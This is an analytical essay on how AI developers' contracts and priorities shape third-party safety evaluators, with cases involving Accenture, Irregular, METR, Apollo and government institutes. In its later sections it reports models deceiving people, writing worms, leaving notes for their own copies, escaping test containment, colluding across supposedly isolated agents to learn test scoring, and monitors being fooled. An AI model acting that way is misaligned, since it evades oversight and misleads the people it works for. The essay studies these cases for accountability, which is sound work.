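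Accenture's size as a customer may also make it harder for Anthropic to punish an honest evaluator. A small evaluator that upsets Anthropic can lose its access, but if Anthropic dismissed Faculty's team for writing a harsh report, it might damage its relationship with one of its best customers. This would give Faculty more freedom than most paid evaluators have, if Accenture's managers were willing to defend the team. They might, however, prefer to settle the matter quietly, since both companies profit from the partnership.

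Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, arguing that Accenture understands how businesses use AI and will bring that perspective to the evaluations. This is a fair point, since a consultant who has watched a bank's staff use Claude may think of a failure that a laboratory researcher wouldn't. But Accenture could share that knowledge by advising an independent evaluator instead of being the evaluator itself.

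The announcements also fit Gieryn's theory quite well. Anthropic calls the work "independent evaluation", while Accenture describes its evaluators as working "alongside Anthropic's internal teams". Accenture ends its announcement with its strategy, which includes being its customers' preferred partner and leading in the "safe, widespread adoption of AI". These descriptions could all be accurate, but they suit different audiences. Someone deciding whether to trust a report needs to know who can publish it, and Accenture doesn't mention publication in its announcement.

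The contract could also complicate Faculty's relationship with the British government. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* links to a report that Anthropic had excluded the AI Security Institute from pre-release testing for the first time, with a model called Mythos 5.1. If Faculty's team saw a model that Anthropic was withholding from the institute, Faculty, a former government contractor, would know about risks that the government didn't and would presumably have to keep them secret. Anthropic could prevent this by allowing its evaluators to share serious findings with governments.

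### Irregular and the 2026 testing incidents

Irregular is much smaller and more specialised than Accenture. It builds and runs simulated computer networks in which developers test how well their models carry out cyberattacks. Dan Lahav, a former IBM researcher, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google, started it in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Irregular has about 35 employees, has raised $80 million from the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and was valued at $450 million in 2025.

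Irregular's known clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. StartupCafe's profile mentions no government contracts, so the company's public reputation comes mainly from its work for developers.

In May 2026, models from all four companies reached real computer systems during tests hosted by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Irregular confirmed that the same issue caused the incidents at all four companies.

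This was mainly a failure of competence, and there is no sign that Irregular was trying to please a client. It still damaged Irregular's credibility in Cash and colleagues' sense, because people hire a security testing firm to keep dangerous tests contained, and Irregular hadn't done so. StartupCafe reports that some specialists thought others had exaggerated the seriousness of the incidents, because the models were doing what the tests asked. But if the tests weren't supposed to touch real systems, Irregular or its clients should have been monitoring outside traffic and stopped the tests at once. The scores may also be unreliable, since a model with internet access can get help that the test's designers didn't intend.

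The clients seem to have noticed the problem before Irregular did. A few days after Anthropic began analysing the data, it told Irregular that Claude might have reached the internet, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Irregular says it informed the affected developers in late July, roughly two months after the incidents.

The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported on 6 August that Meta had done the same. Google confirmed its own only in September, about seven weeks after Anthropic. For much of that time, readers could easily have thought that several models had broken out independently. Constantin points out that this would have been news about what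 the models could do, whereas one badly configured test reflects how companies manage a supplier.

Irregular was in the best position to correct this impression, since it knew which developers the problem had affected. In August it confirmed that the first three companies' incidents had the same cause, but it confirmed Google's only after Google had done so. Irregular probably owed each client confidentiality, and a contractor can't normally announce a client's security incident. Even so, it could have asked permission to publish the total number of affected developers without naming them. Publishing that number would have shown the public that the problem was wider than the disclosures suggested.

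Irregular and the developers also had a shared interest in how people understood the incidents. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped through a sophisticated attack and that it had no unresolved problems. The developers pointed to Irregular's configuration. Gieryn would expect this kind of boundary-work after a failure, because it attributes the failure to the configuration and leaves the models and the science of testing largely unquestioned. The explanation seems correct but incomplete, since the models still had to find and exploit weaknesses in real systems, which is also evidence of their abilities.

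The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*. A government evaluator with no commercial clients evidently has to solve many of the same containment problems as Irregular.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular. They may have accepted its explanation and thought it had fixed the fault, but they may also have had few alternatives. Sandeep Bhimireddy, who runs the business software startup Von AI, told CNBC that Irregular was one of the few organisations able to do such advanced testing, and named METR and Apollo Research as others. A client's decision to stay is therefore weaker evidence of quality here than it would be in a market with dozens of suppliers.

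The shortage of alternatives should also make it easier for specialist evaluators to be frank. Irregular kept at least two major clients after an episode that embarrassed all of them, so it could probably have survived publishing an unwelcome finding. Many evaluators may fear losing clients more than they need to. But developers may forgive a technical mistake they can blame on a supplier more readily than a report in which the evaluator blames them.

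### Ways of keeping several clients' trust

Publishing methods is the easiest way for an evaluator to win scientists' trust without revealing what it found out about a client. Irregular said after the incidents that it was preparing a white paper on how to contain models and run security tests safely. The paper could help the whole field, especially evaluators who have made the same mistake without noticing. But scientists would learn more from a full account of what went wrong than from advice on good practice. Such an account would explain who set up the connection, why nobody noticed the outside traffic, and which test results Irregular no longer trusts. It would also be harder to publish because it concerns four clients.

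Large firms often separate the teams that work for competing clients, with separate files and a ban on discussing the work across teams. This can protect secrets quite well. Accenture has about 799,000 employees and could easily keep its evaluators away from the people who sell Claude projects. Irregular, with about 35 employees, would struggle to give four competing developers separate teams.

Separating the teams does much less to address financial conflicts of interest, because both teams earn money for the same owners. At Accenture, the teams also share a senior executive, Warner, who is both Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer. Warner is therefore responsible for the evaluators and also helps shape the technology strategy of a company that has built a business around Claude. Accenture could reduce these conflicts by having Faculty's evaluators report to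 someone with no responsibility for sales or technology partnerships, and by basing the evaluators' pay on the quality of their work.

An evaluator can also refuse work that would create a conflict, which is more convincing than other tactics because the evaluator gives up income. METR refuses fees from developers but still works with several governments. It belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and California's cybersecurity task force, and it is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute. METR can afford to refuse developers' fees because donors pay for its work, whereas Irregular would have to replace most of its income if it did the same.

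If Accenture really invests $200 million a year, it could decline Anthropic's fee and pay for its own evaluators. That would remove one of its conflicts at little cost, but it still wouldn't be independent, because it would still be selling Claude services. Giving up the Claude business would remove the larger conflict, but no consulting firm is likely to do that for an evaluation contract.

Evaluators often use one client as a reference for the next. When Accenture announced the Anthropic contract, it cited Faculty's testing for leading AI developers and its work in government, defence and healthcare. Such references are useful to a developer about to share an unreleased model, because a firm that has handled military or health data has probably passed serious security checks.

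References are much weaker evidence of whether an evaluator's findings are right. The British government hired Faculty more than once, but the contracts don't show how accurate the tests were, and one was awarded without a competition. References can also become circular if a government hires a firm because developers trust it, and developers then hire it because the government did. Irregular could cite four leading developers as clients, but none of them prevented the fault in its test environment. An evaluator would provide better evidence by letting another organisation repeat some of its tests and publishing the comparison.

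Having several clients has benefits. An evaluator with ten clients that pay equal amounts loses only a tenth of its income if one leaves, so it can be firmer with each. It can compare developers and notice when one has a weakness that the others have fixed. It can also pass on what it learns from one client to the others. Once Anthropic had told Irregular about the internet connection, Irregular could alert the other affected companies, which might otherwise have taken much longer to find the problem.

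The same arrangement allowed one mistake to affect four developers. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight. He was talking about power, but his warning also makes practical sense, because if every developer uses the same evaluator, nobody else is in a position to notice the problems it misses at all of them.

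Extra clients also protect an evaluator only when their interests differ. Suppose the evaluator with ten clients finds that a safety method fails. If only one client uses the method, publishing the finding puts a tenth of the evaluator's income at risk, and the other nine clients may be pleased. If all ten use it, publishing could upset every client. A government client might offset that pressure, unless it has been encouraging businesses to adopt AI and would also prefer not to hear that the method fails.

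## How clients influence which questions are asked

A client can shape an evaluator's work by deciding what it studies, even if the client never changes a result. Suppose a company commissions ten tests of whether its model helps hackers and none of whether it gives teenagers bad medical advice. All ten reports could be accurate, and the public would still learn nothing about the medical advice. Giving the evaluator editorial control over its reports wouldn't help, because it would have no findings on medical advice to publish.

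### How a client sets the scope

Governments often set the scope in a tender or an order form. The UK institute's contract with Faculty in early 2024, for example, named its subjects in advance. A firm that considered unemployment more urgent would have needed another funder to study it. Companies tend to negotiate the scope instead, as OpenAI did when it agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

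Limited time also restricts which questions evaluators can investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first, and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A small team can try to reconstruct an attack in six days, but it would struggle to also find out why the company's managers hadn't prevented it.

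Over several years, the kinds of tests clients pay for change what an evaluator is able to study. If its clients pay for cybersecurity tests, it hires security specialists and builds simulated networks. When a foundation later offers it money to study elections, it may have nobody qualified to do the work. This change can happen without anyone being pressured, and it is slow to reverse.

Clients also reward findings they can act on. A safety engineer at a developer can fix a fault in a safeguard within days, but can't do much about a finding that the company releases models too quickly. An evaluator that wants to be useful will learn to bring the engineer more problems the engineer can fix, and will probably think of this as good service. The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors a confirming and supplementing role, which is also useful but starts from claims the company has already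 chosen to make.

The choice of baseline can determine what an evaluation finds. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) recommended measuring AI risks as a change from an appropriate baseline. The company had tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. Half the participants had only non-AI sources such as the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift". Comparing the two groups was a sensible way to isolate what the model added.

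If a client asks only how each new model compares with the previous year's, an honest evaluator could report a small change every year while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task with the internet alone, 18% can with last year's model, and 20% can with the new one. The new model adds only 2 percentage points to last year's success rate, but it doubles the rate for the internet alone.

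Better disclosure of methods wouldn't reveal most of these choices. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list is useful for judging whether an answer is right, but it omits who chose the question and what the evaluator wanted to study but the client refused.

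### Depoliticisation in aid, auditing and government

A narrow question becomes a political problem when its answer replaces a decision that the public might want to make. The anthropologist James Ferguson described how this happens in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of a rural development project in Lesotho funded by the World Bank and the Canadian government's aid agency.

Lesotho's people had supplied labour to South Africa for generations, and most rural income came from men who worked there, largely in the mines. The World Bank nonetheless described Lesotho as a country of traditional farmers whom the modern economy had barely reached. Ferguson argued that this description persisted because it suited what a development agency could do. An agency can build roads and improve livestock, but it can't do much about apartheid or the way South African employers used Lesotho's workers.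 The development project mostly failed to improve farming, but it extended the government's presence in a remote district where the opposition had support. The people running the project treated this as a technical matter too.

Ferguson explained this by which descriptions of a problem an institution can use, and didn't claim that anyone had planned it. His explanation applies fairly well to AI evaluators, who can run tests but can't change who owns the companies. The comparison is weaker on accuracy, because the Bank's account of Lesotho was badly wrong, whereas an AI evaluator's narrow finding can be entirely correct.

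In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the rapid growth of auditing in Britain from the 1980s. He argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own systems of control rather than the quality of its work. A hospital or university therefore had to produce procedures and records that an auditor could inspect, and these could replace its original purposes. Power thought that audits often gave people comfort without much insight, and that a clean report could discourage further questions. His book interprets a broad trend and doesn't measure how much public debate audits displaced.

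Political scientists have studied the same process from the government's side. In *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006), Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller described three ways in which politicians distance themselves from a decision:

- They can give it to a body at arm's length, as the British government did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates.
- They can adopt a rule that limits their own discretion, such as a limit on borrowing.
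- They can persuade the public that nobody could reasonably decide otherwise, for example because global markets leave no choice.

Flinders and Buller stress that the decision is still political after it moves somewhere voters have less influence on it. They also note that politicians can have respectable reasons for moving it, and few economists would want ministers to set interest rates before an election.

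An AI safety threshold can work like the second of these tactics, except that a company often writes the rule. Suppose a developer decides to release a model only if it raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous biological task by less than 5 percentage points. An evaluator measures an increase of 4 points and correctly reports that the model is below the threshold.

If 50 people a year would seriously attempt the task, a 4-point increase in the success rate means about two extra successes a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each success could do, what benefits the model brings, and whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. A legislature might choose a limit of 1 point, or allow 10 because the model speeds up medical research. The evaluator can determine whether the model passes the threshold, but has no special authority on who may decide what risk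 the public bears. If journalists and officials treat the evaluator's result as settling that question too, the company has made a public decision almost unnoticed.

### The 2025 changes at the British and American institutes

Governments can openly change which questions are asked. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

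The announcement also quoted Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, saying that the institute's work wouldn't change. The two statements can't both be completely right, because the institute's first results, in early 2024, included a finding of racial bias in an image generator's pictures.

The known contracts show little sign that contractors changed direction after ministers announced the new name and narrower remit, mainly because their work was already about security. Both of Faculty's safety contracts began before the change, so the outside work seems to have been narrow already.

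The institute still published politically sensitive research months after the change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), some of them at the institute, tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A new name is therefore a poor guide to everything an institute studies, though bias might still have received more attention under the old remit.

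The American changes were sharper, and they are the clearest available case of a government client rewriting the questions in its partners' agreements. In *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025), the journalist Will Knight reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's partners. The instructions dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

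In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

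CAISI's work followed the new instructions. That September it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI found that when testers used a common method for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Lutnick cited the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

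CAISI's client had an obvious interest in the question, since the Commerce Department wants other countries to buy American AI, though the findings may well be accurate. Political bias also remained a subject when the model was Chinese, even after "fairness" had disappeared from the partners' instructions.

There is less evidence on whether outside organisations adopted the new priorities. METR, a member of the American consortium, kept studying loss of control with its donors' money. University researchers with their own grants could also ignore the new priorities. An organisation that depended on federal contracts would have found it much harder to ignore them, but the proposals it abandoned would rarely become public.

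### OpenAI's priorities for outside assessors

The four areas that OpenAI set for outside assessors in September 2026 are its own list of questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describe them:

- Safety cases: whether the company's arguments for the safety of training, testing, internal use and release hold up, and whether its teams followed the conditions in them.
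- Safeguards: whether they survive attempts to get round them, and whether they stop a model from giving serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Dangerous capabilities: how much a model can do in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and improving itself.
- Incidents: what happened in critical cases of misalignment.

The seven principles for this work include clearly defined questions that both sides agree on, access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, competent and independent assessors, and responsible publication.

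The principle of agreed questions protects the evaluator from a company that changes the task halfway through or complains afterwards that the evaluator tested the wrong thing. It also gives the company a veto over the subject, so an evaluator could be completely free to reach its own conclusions and still never get permission to examine a particular subject.

These four areas include some uncomfortable questions for OpenAI. For example, assessors would examine whether its training methods reward deception. Constantin quotes the company as wanting assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and find risks it has missed. A safety case also has to state its uncertainties and the remaining risk, and a legislature could use that information to decide that the risk was too high.

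However, the areas leave out effects on jobs, bias, users' mental health, privacy, energy use, and the power that a few companies may gain. They also leave out whether OpenAI should be the one to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable. California raised a related question when it sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. An assessor could check whether a team followed a safety case without learning much about whether that allegation is true.

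The third area closely matches the risks that OpenAI was already tracking. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The three categories that met these criteria were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

These criteria favour sudden disasters. A gradual fall in employment could be severe and measurable, but it wouldn't be instantaneous, and a government could argue that retraining would remedy it. Bias in hiring isn't new, because human managers were biased before AI. A company has good reasons to prepare specially for disasters that leave no time to react. But when it gives outside assessors its list of tracked risks, the criteria it wrote for its own planning also limit what they study.

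Persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI tracked under its framework in early 2024. OpenAI removed it in the 2025 update and said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures are separate from the framework's capability thresholds, so an assessor who checks a model against the thresholds no longer has one for persuasion.

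In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) also described a network of outside testers that included civil society organisations and covered "societal harms". That work may be continuing separately, but the September 2026 priorities show which subjects OpenAI chose when it offered outsiders much deeper access.

The first assignments were even narrower. OpenAI said, in a passage thezvi quotes, that they would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assignments is an investigation of a particular incident, although incidents had been one of OpenAI's priorities two months earlier.

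### Neglected harms

Research on published evaluations suggests that developers give social effects much less attention than outsiders do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and interviewed developers. They looked at subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour behind the models.

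Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could provide reliable information on some subjects, such as where the training data came from or what training cost. In the interviews, developers said they often gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

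The interviews are good evidence that commercial interests influence the questions developers ask about their own models. They are weaker evidence about contract-funded evaluators, because many of the outsiders in the study were academics who chose to study bias and didn't need a developer's permission. A researcher can measure unequal performance on a public model, but deceptive behaviour during training is much harder to study without the company's help. Developers therefore have the most control over research on subjects that need special access.

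*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

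The law covers only tools that largely replace or strongly guide a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer could have decided it didn't apply. The required audits compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejected most disabled applicants could pass, and the employer could still honestly say that an independent auditor had checked it for bias.

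### Whether evaluations defer political decisions

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) argue that evaluations are harmful. They say that finding a dangerous capability helps only if a law then stops the company from using the model, and that evaluators have drawn money and talented people away from campaigning for such a law. They add that companies can meanwhile point to the evaluations as a sign of outside oversight.

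Critics also argue that evaluations misplace the burden of proof. In most voluntary arrangements, a company can proceed unless someone shows that its model is dangerous, but these critics think the company should have to show that the model is safe.

Who bears the burden of proof can determine whether a model is released, given the same test results. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If critics have to prove danger, they have no evidence and the release goes ahead. If the company has to show that the rate is below 5%, it needs at least 59 failures in a row. The measurement method is the same under both rules, so choosing between them is a political decision that more testing can't settle.

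The criticism about the burden of proof is strong, but it applies mainly to the rules around evaluations. Even if a law required the company to provide the 59 failures, an evaluator would still have to run the test. American drug regulation developed roughly this way. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, it required them to show that new drugs worked. Regulators could enforce the later law partly because they already had staff who could judge evidence about drugs. Evaluators who learn to test AI now may similarly make a strict law easier to write and enforce.

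The claim that evaluations take effort away from legislation is hard to check because it depends on what evaluators and their donors would otherwise have done. Many people who are good at testing models would probably make poor lobbyists. Evaluations have also given campaigners material. NPR reports that a recent finding about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development caused concern in the field, where some people are calling for new regulation of the practice. This narrow measurement seems to have made the political argument more urgent.

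Another advantage of narrow questions is that evaluators can answer them. Two people with opposite views on regulation could use the same experiment to settle whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but not whether a company is good for society. Evaluators who answered the second question anyway would lose some of the trust that makes their measurements useful. Narrow tests can also have practical benefits. For example, developers fixed safeguards after American and British government testing, though this is a much smaller step than stopping a release.

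Some evaluators are careful to leave the larger decision to others. The British institute wrote in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that its tests were not comprehensive and that it didn't aim to declare any system safe. Others take part in politics openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI, and Brundage's institute calls for independent audits of developers. Such recommendations often ask for more or better evaluation, which would benefit evaluators. It would be better evidence against depoliticisation if an evaluator publicly said how much risk a legislature should accept, or that a company should not be allowed to make that decision.

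### Clients, methods and evaluators' own beliefs

When an evaluator does not test a subject, the client may have excluded it, nobody may know how to test it, or the evaluator may consider it unimportant. The available evidence points to different causes in different cases.

| Subject | Most likely reason for the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal incidents, absent from METR's assignment at OpenAI | Client | METR asked to study them |
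| Bias, dropped by the British institute | Client | The government announced it, and the institute had already tested for bias |
| Jobs, absent from most tests before release | Mostly method | The effects depend on what employers do after release |
| Loss of control, prominent in METR's research | Mostly beliefs | METR takes no company fees and chose the subject |
| Persuasion, outside OpenAI's tracked risks | Unclear | OpenAI wrote the criteria, but lasting harm is hard to measure |

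It is unclear whether persuasion counts as a measurable risk, because researchers can measure only part of it. Hackenburg and colleagues could tell whether a conversation changed someone's stated opinion, but it is much harder to tell whether thousands of such conversations would change an election. A company that requires risks to be measurable can therefore exclude persuasion for a legitimate scientific reason while also avoiding an awkward subject.

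The causes can reinforce each other. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the work at OpenAI builds on earlier joint research into scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. Apollo already cared about scheming, so OpenAI didn't need to push it towards the subject. But OpenAI could choose Apollo over an evaluator that cared more about jobs or elections, and the contract will give Apollo's specialists more experience with scheming. Over time, better tests will also make scheming look like a more scientific subject than jobs or elections.

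Comparing a client's project with work the evaluator chose without that client can help show the client's influence. At OpenAI, Transluce will review tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's report on mental health and GPT-4o shows that it also has some interest in harms to users, so its own beliefs don't explain why the pilot leaves out most of those harms. The client's priorities are a more likely reason, though a six-week project can't cover everything. Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if evaluators published the questions they had proposed alongside those the client accepted. METR's published proposal already allows part of that comparison.

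## What evaluators have published and what it shows about drift

Evaluators have published several findings that the companies they assessed had reason to dislike. Four reports from May 2025 to November 2026 are especially useful for judging drift toward what clients want. Their publication shows that companies cannot silence their evaluators completely. But METR, which refuses fees, wrote or co-wrote three of them, so they reveal more about the pressure of depending on companies for access than about the pressure of being paid by them.

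### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo put the model in staged situations where it could pursue a goal by deceiving people, and found that it used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

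Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card when it released the finished model in May 2025, but didn't state there whether it had paid Apollo. Anthropic controlled the card, so it could have left the advice out. It blamed the behaviour mainly on the early version's extreme obedience to instructions, because many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to achieve a goal at all costs. Anthropic had since changed the model and was confident that the final version behaved much better, but it hadn't asked Apollo to repeat the assessment.

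An outside evaluator had reported the fault, but readers had only Anthropic's word that it was fixed. Publishing the advice also did Anthropic fairly little harm, because it concerned a version that no customer would use. The two organisations kept working together, and Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. This is decent evidence that an evaluator can give harsh advice and be invited back, at least when the developer can say the problem is fixed.

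### Models already at work inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was harder to dismiss in this way, because it covered models that companies were already using. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them in February and March. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

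METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), and a set of incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and was able to disable or fool it with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

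METR took no payment for the report. In its progress report for donors, METR calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but doesn't describe the companies' approval rights or any changes they made in response. Some of the reassuring evidence came from the companies, including statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The main conclusion also applied to the four companies together, which made it less damaging to each than a ranking would have been. Two of the four kept working closely with METR. OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Anthropic opened its research data in August.

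METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It concerned one company and a specific failure. METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

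METR lists this report as a partnership with OpenAI and says it took no compensation, but the listing doesn't include the approval terms. The three researchers had only six days on site. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, later wrote that output from the AI agents that had helped them read the records was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The count of messages is probably more reliable than the account of motive, since a person can check a count without interpreting what hundreds of agents were trying to do.

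OpenAI had less to gain from silence here than in most cases, because the victim was another company. It invited METR and Redwood back to test its monitoring, but it also fired METR's main contact, for reasons the two sides dispute. The assignment it gave METR in November left out the internal incidents METR had asked to study, and so kept METR away from the subject of its last report.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

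METR's next assessment shows how much a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusion. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no fee but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

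The central measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including models the public had never seen, rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable methods give different estimates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4 by treating Mythos, a model from a much larger training run, as a one-off jump instead of part of a steeper trend. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied that the test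 scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. He seems to be right, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the redacted material.

METR estimated overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the best internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is so far above the measured speedup that such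 self-reports can't be a reliable guide to the pace of research. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was much broader than the one Anthropic accepted for METR's embedded work in October, which began separately. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

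Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them as protecting commercial secrets and avoiding "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. The second reason is a good one for hiding a new training method but less convincing for hiding a summary figure of how fast progress has been, unless the figure would reveal the method. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it had a strong financial interest in keeping the same secrets.

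Anthropic limited the investigation as well as the text. It denied a few requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But the check would have helped readers judge whether that division matched the company's public concern about safety.

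METR still published an unwelcome finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold at two years of progress in one year. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's statement was literally true but gave readers little idea how close the company was to a factor of two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

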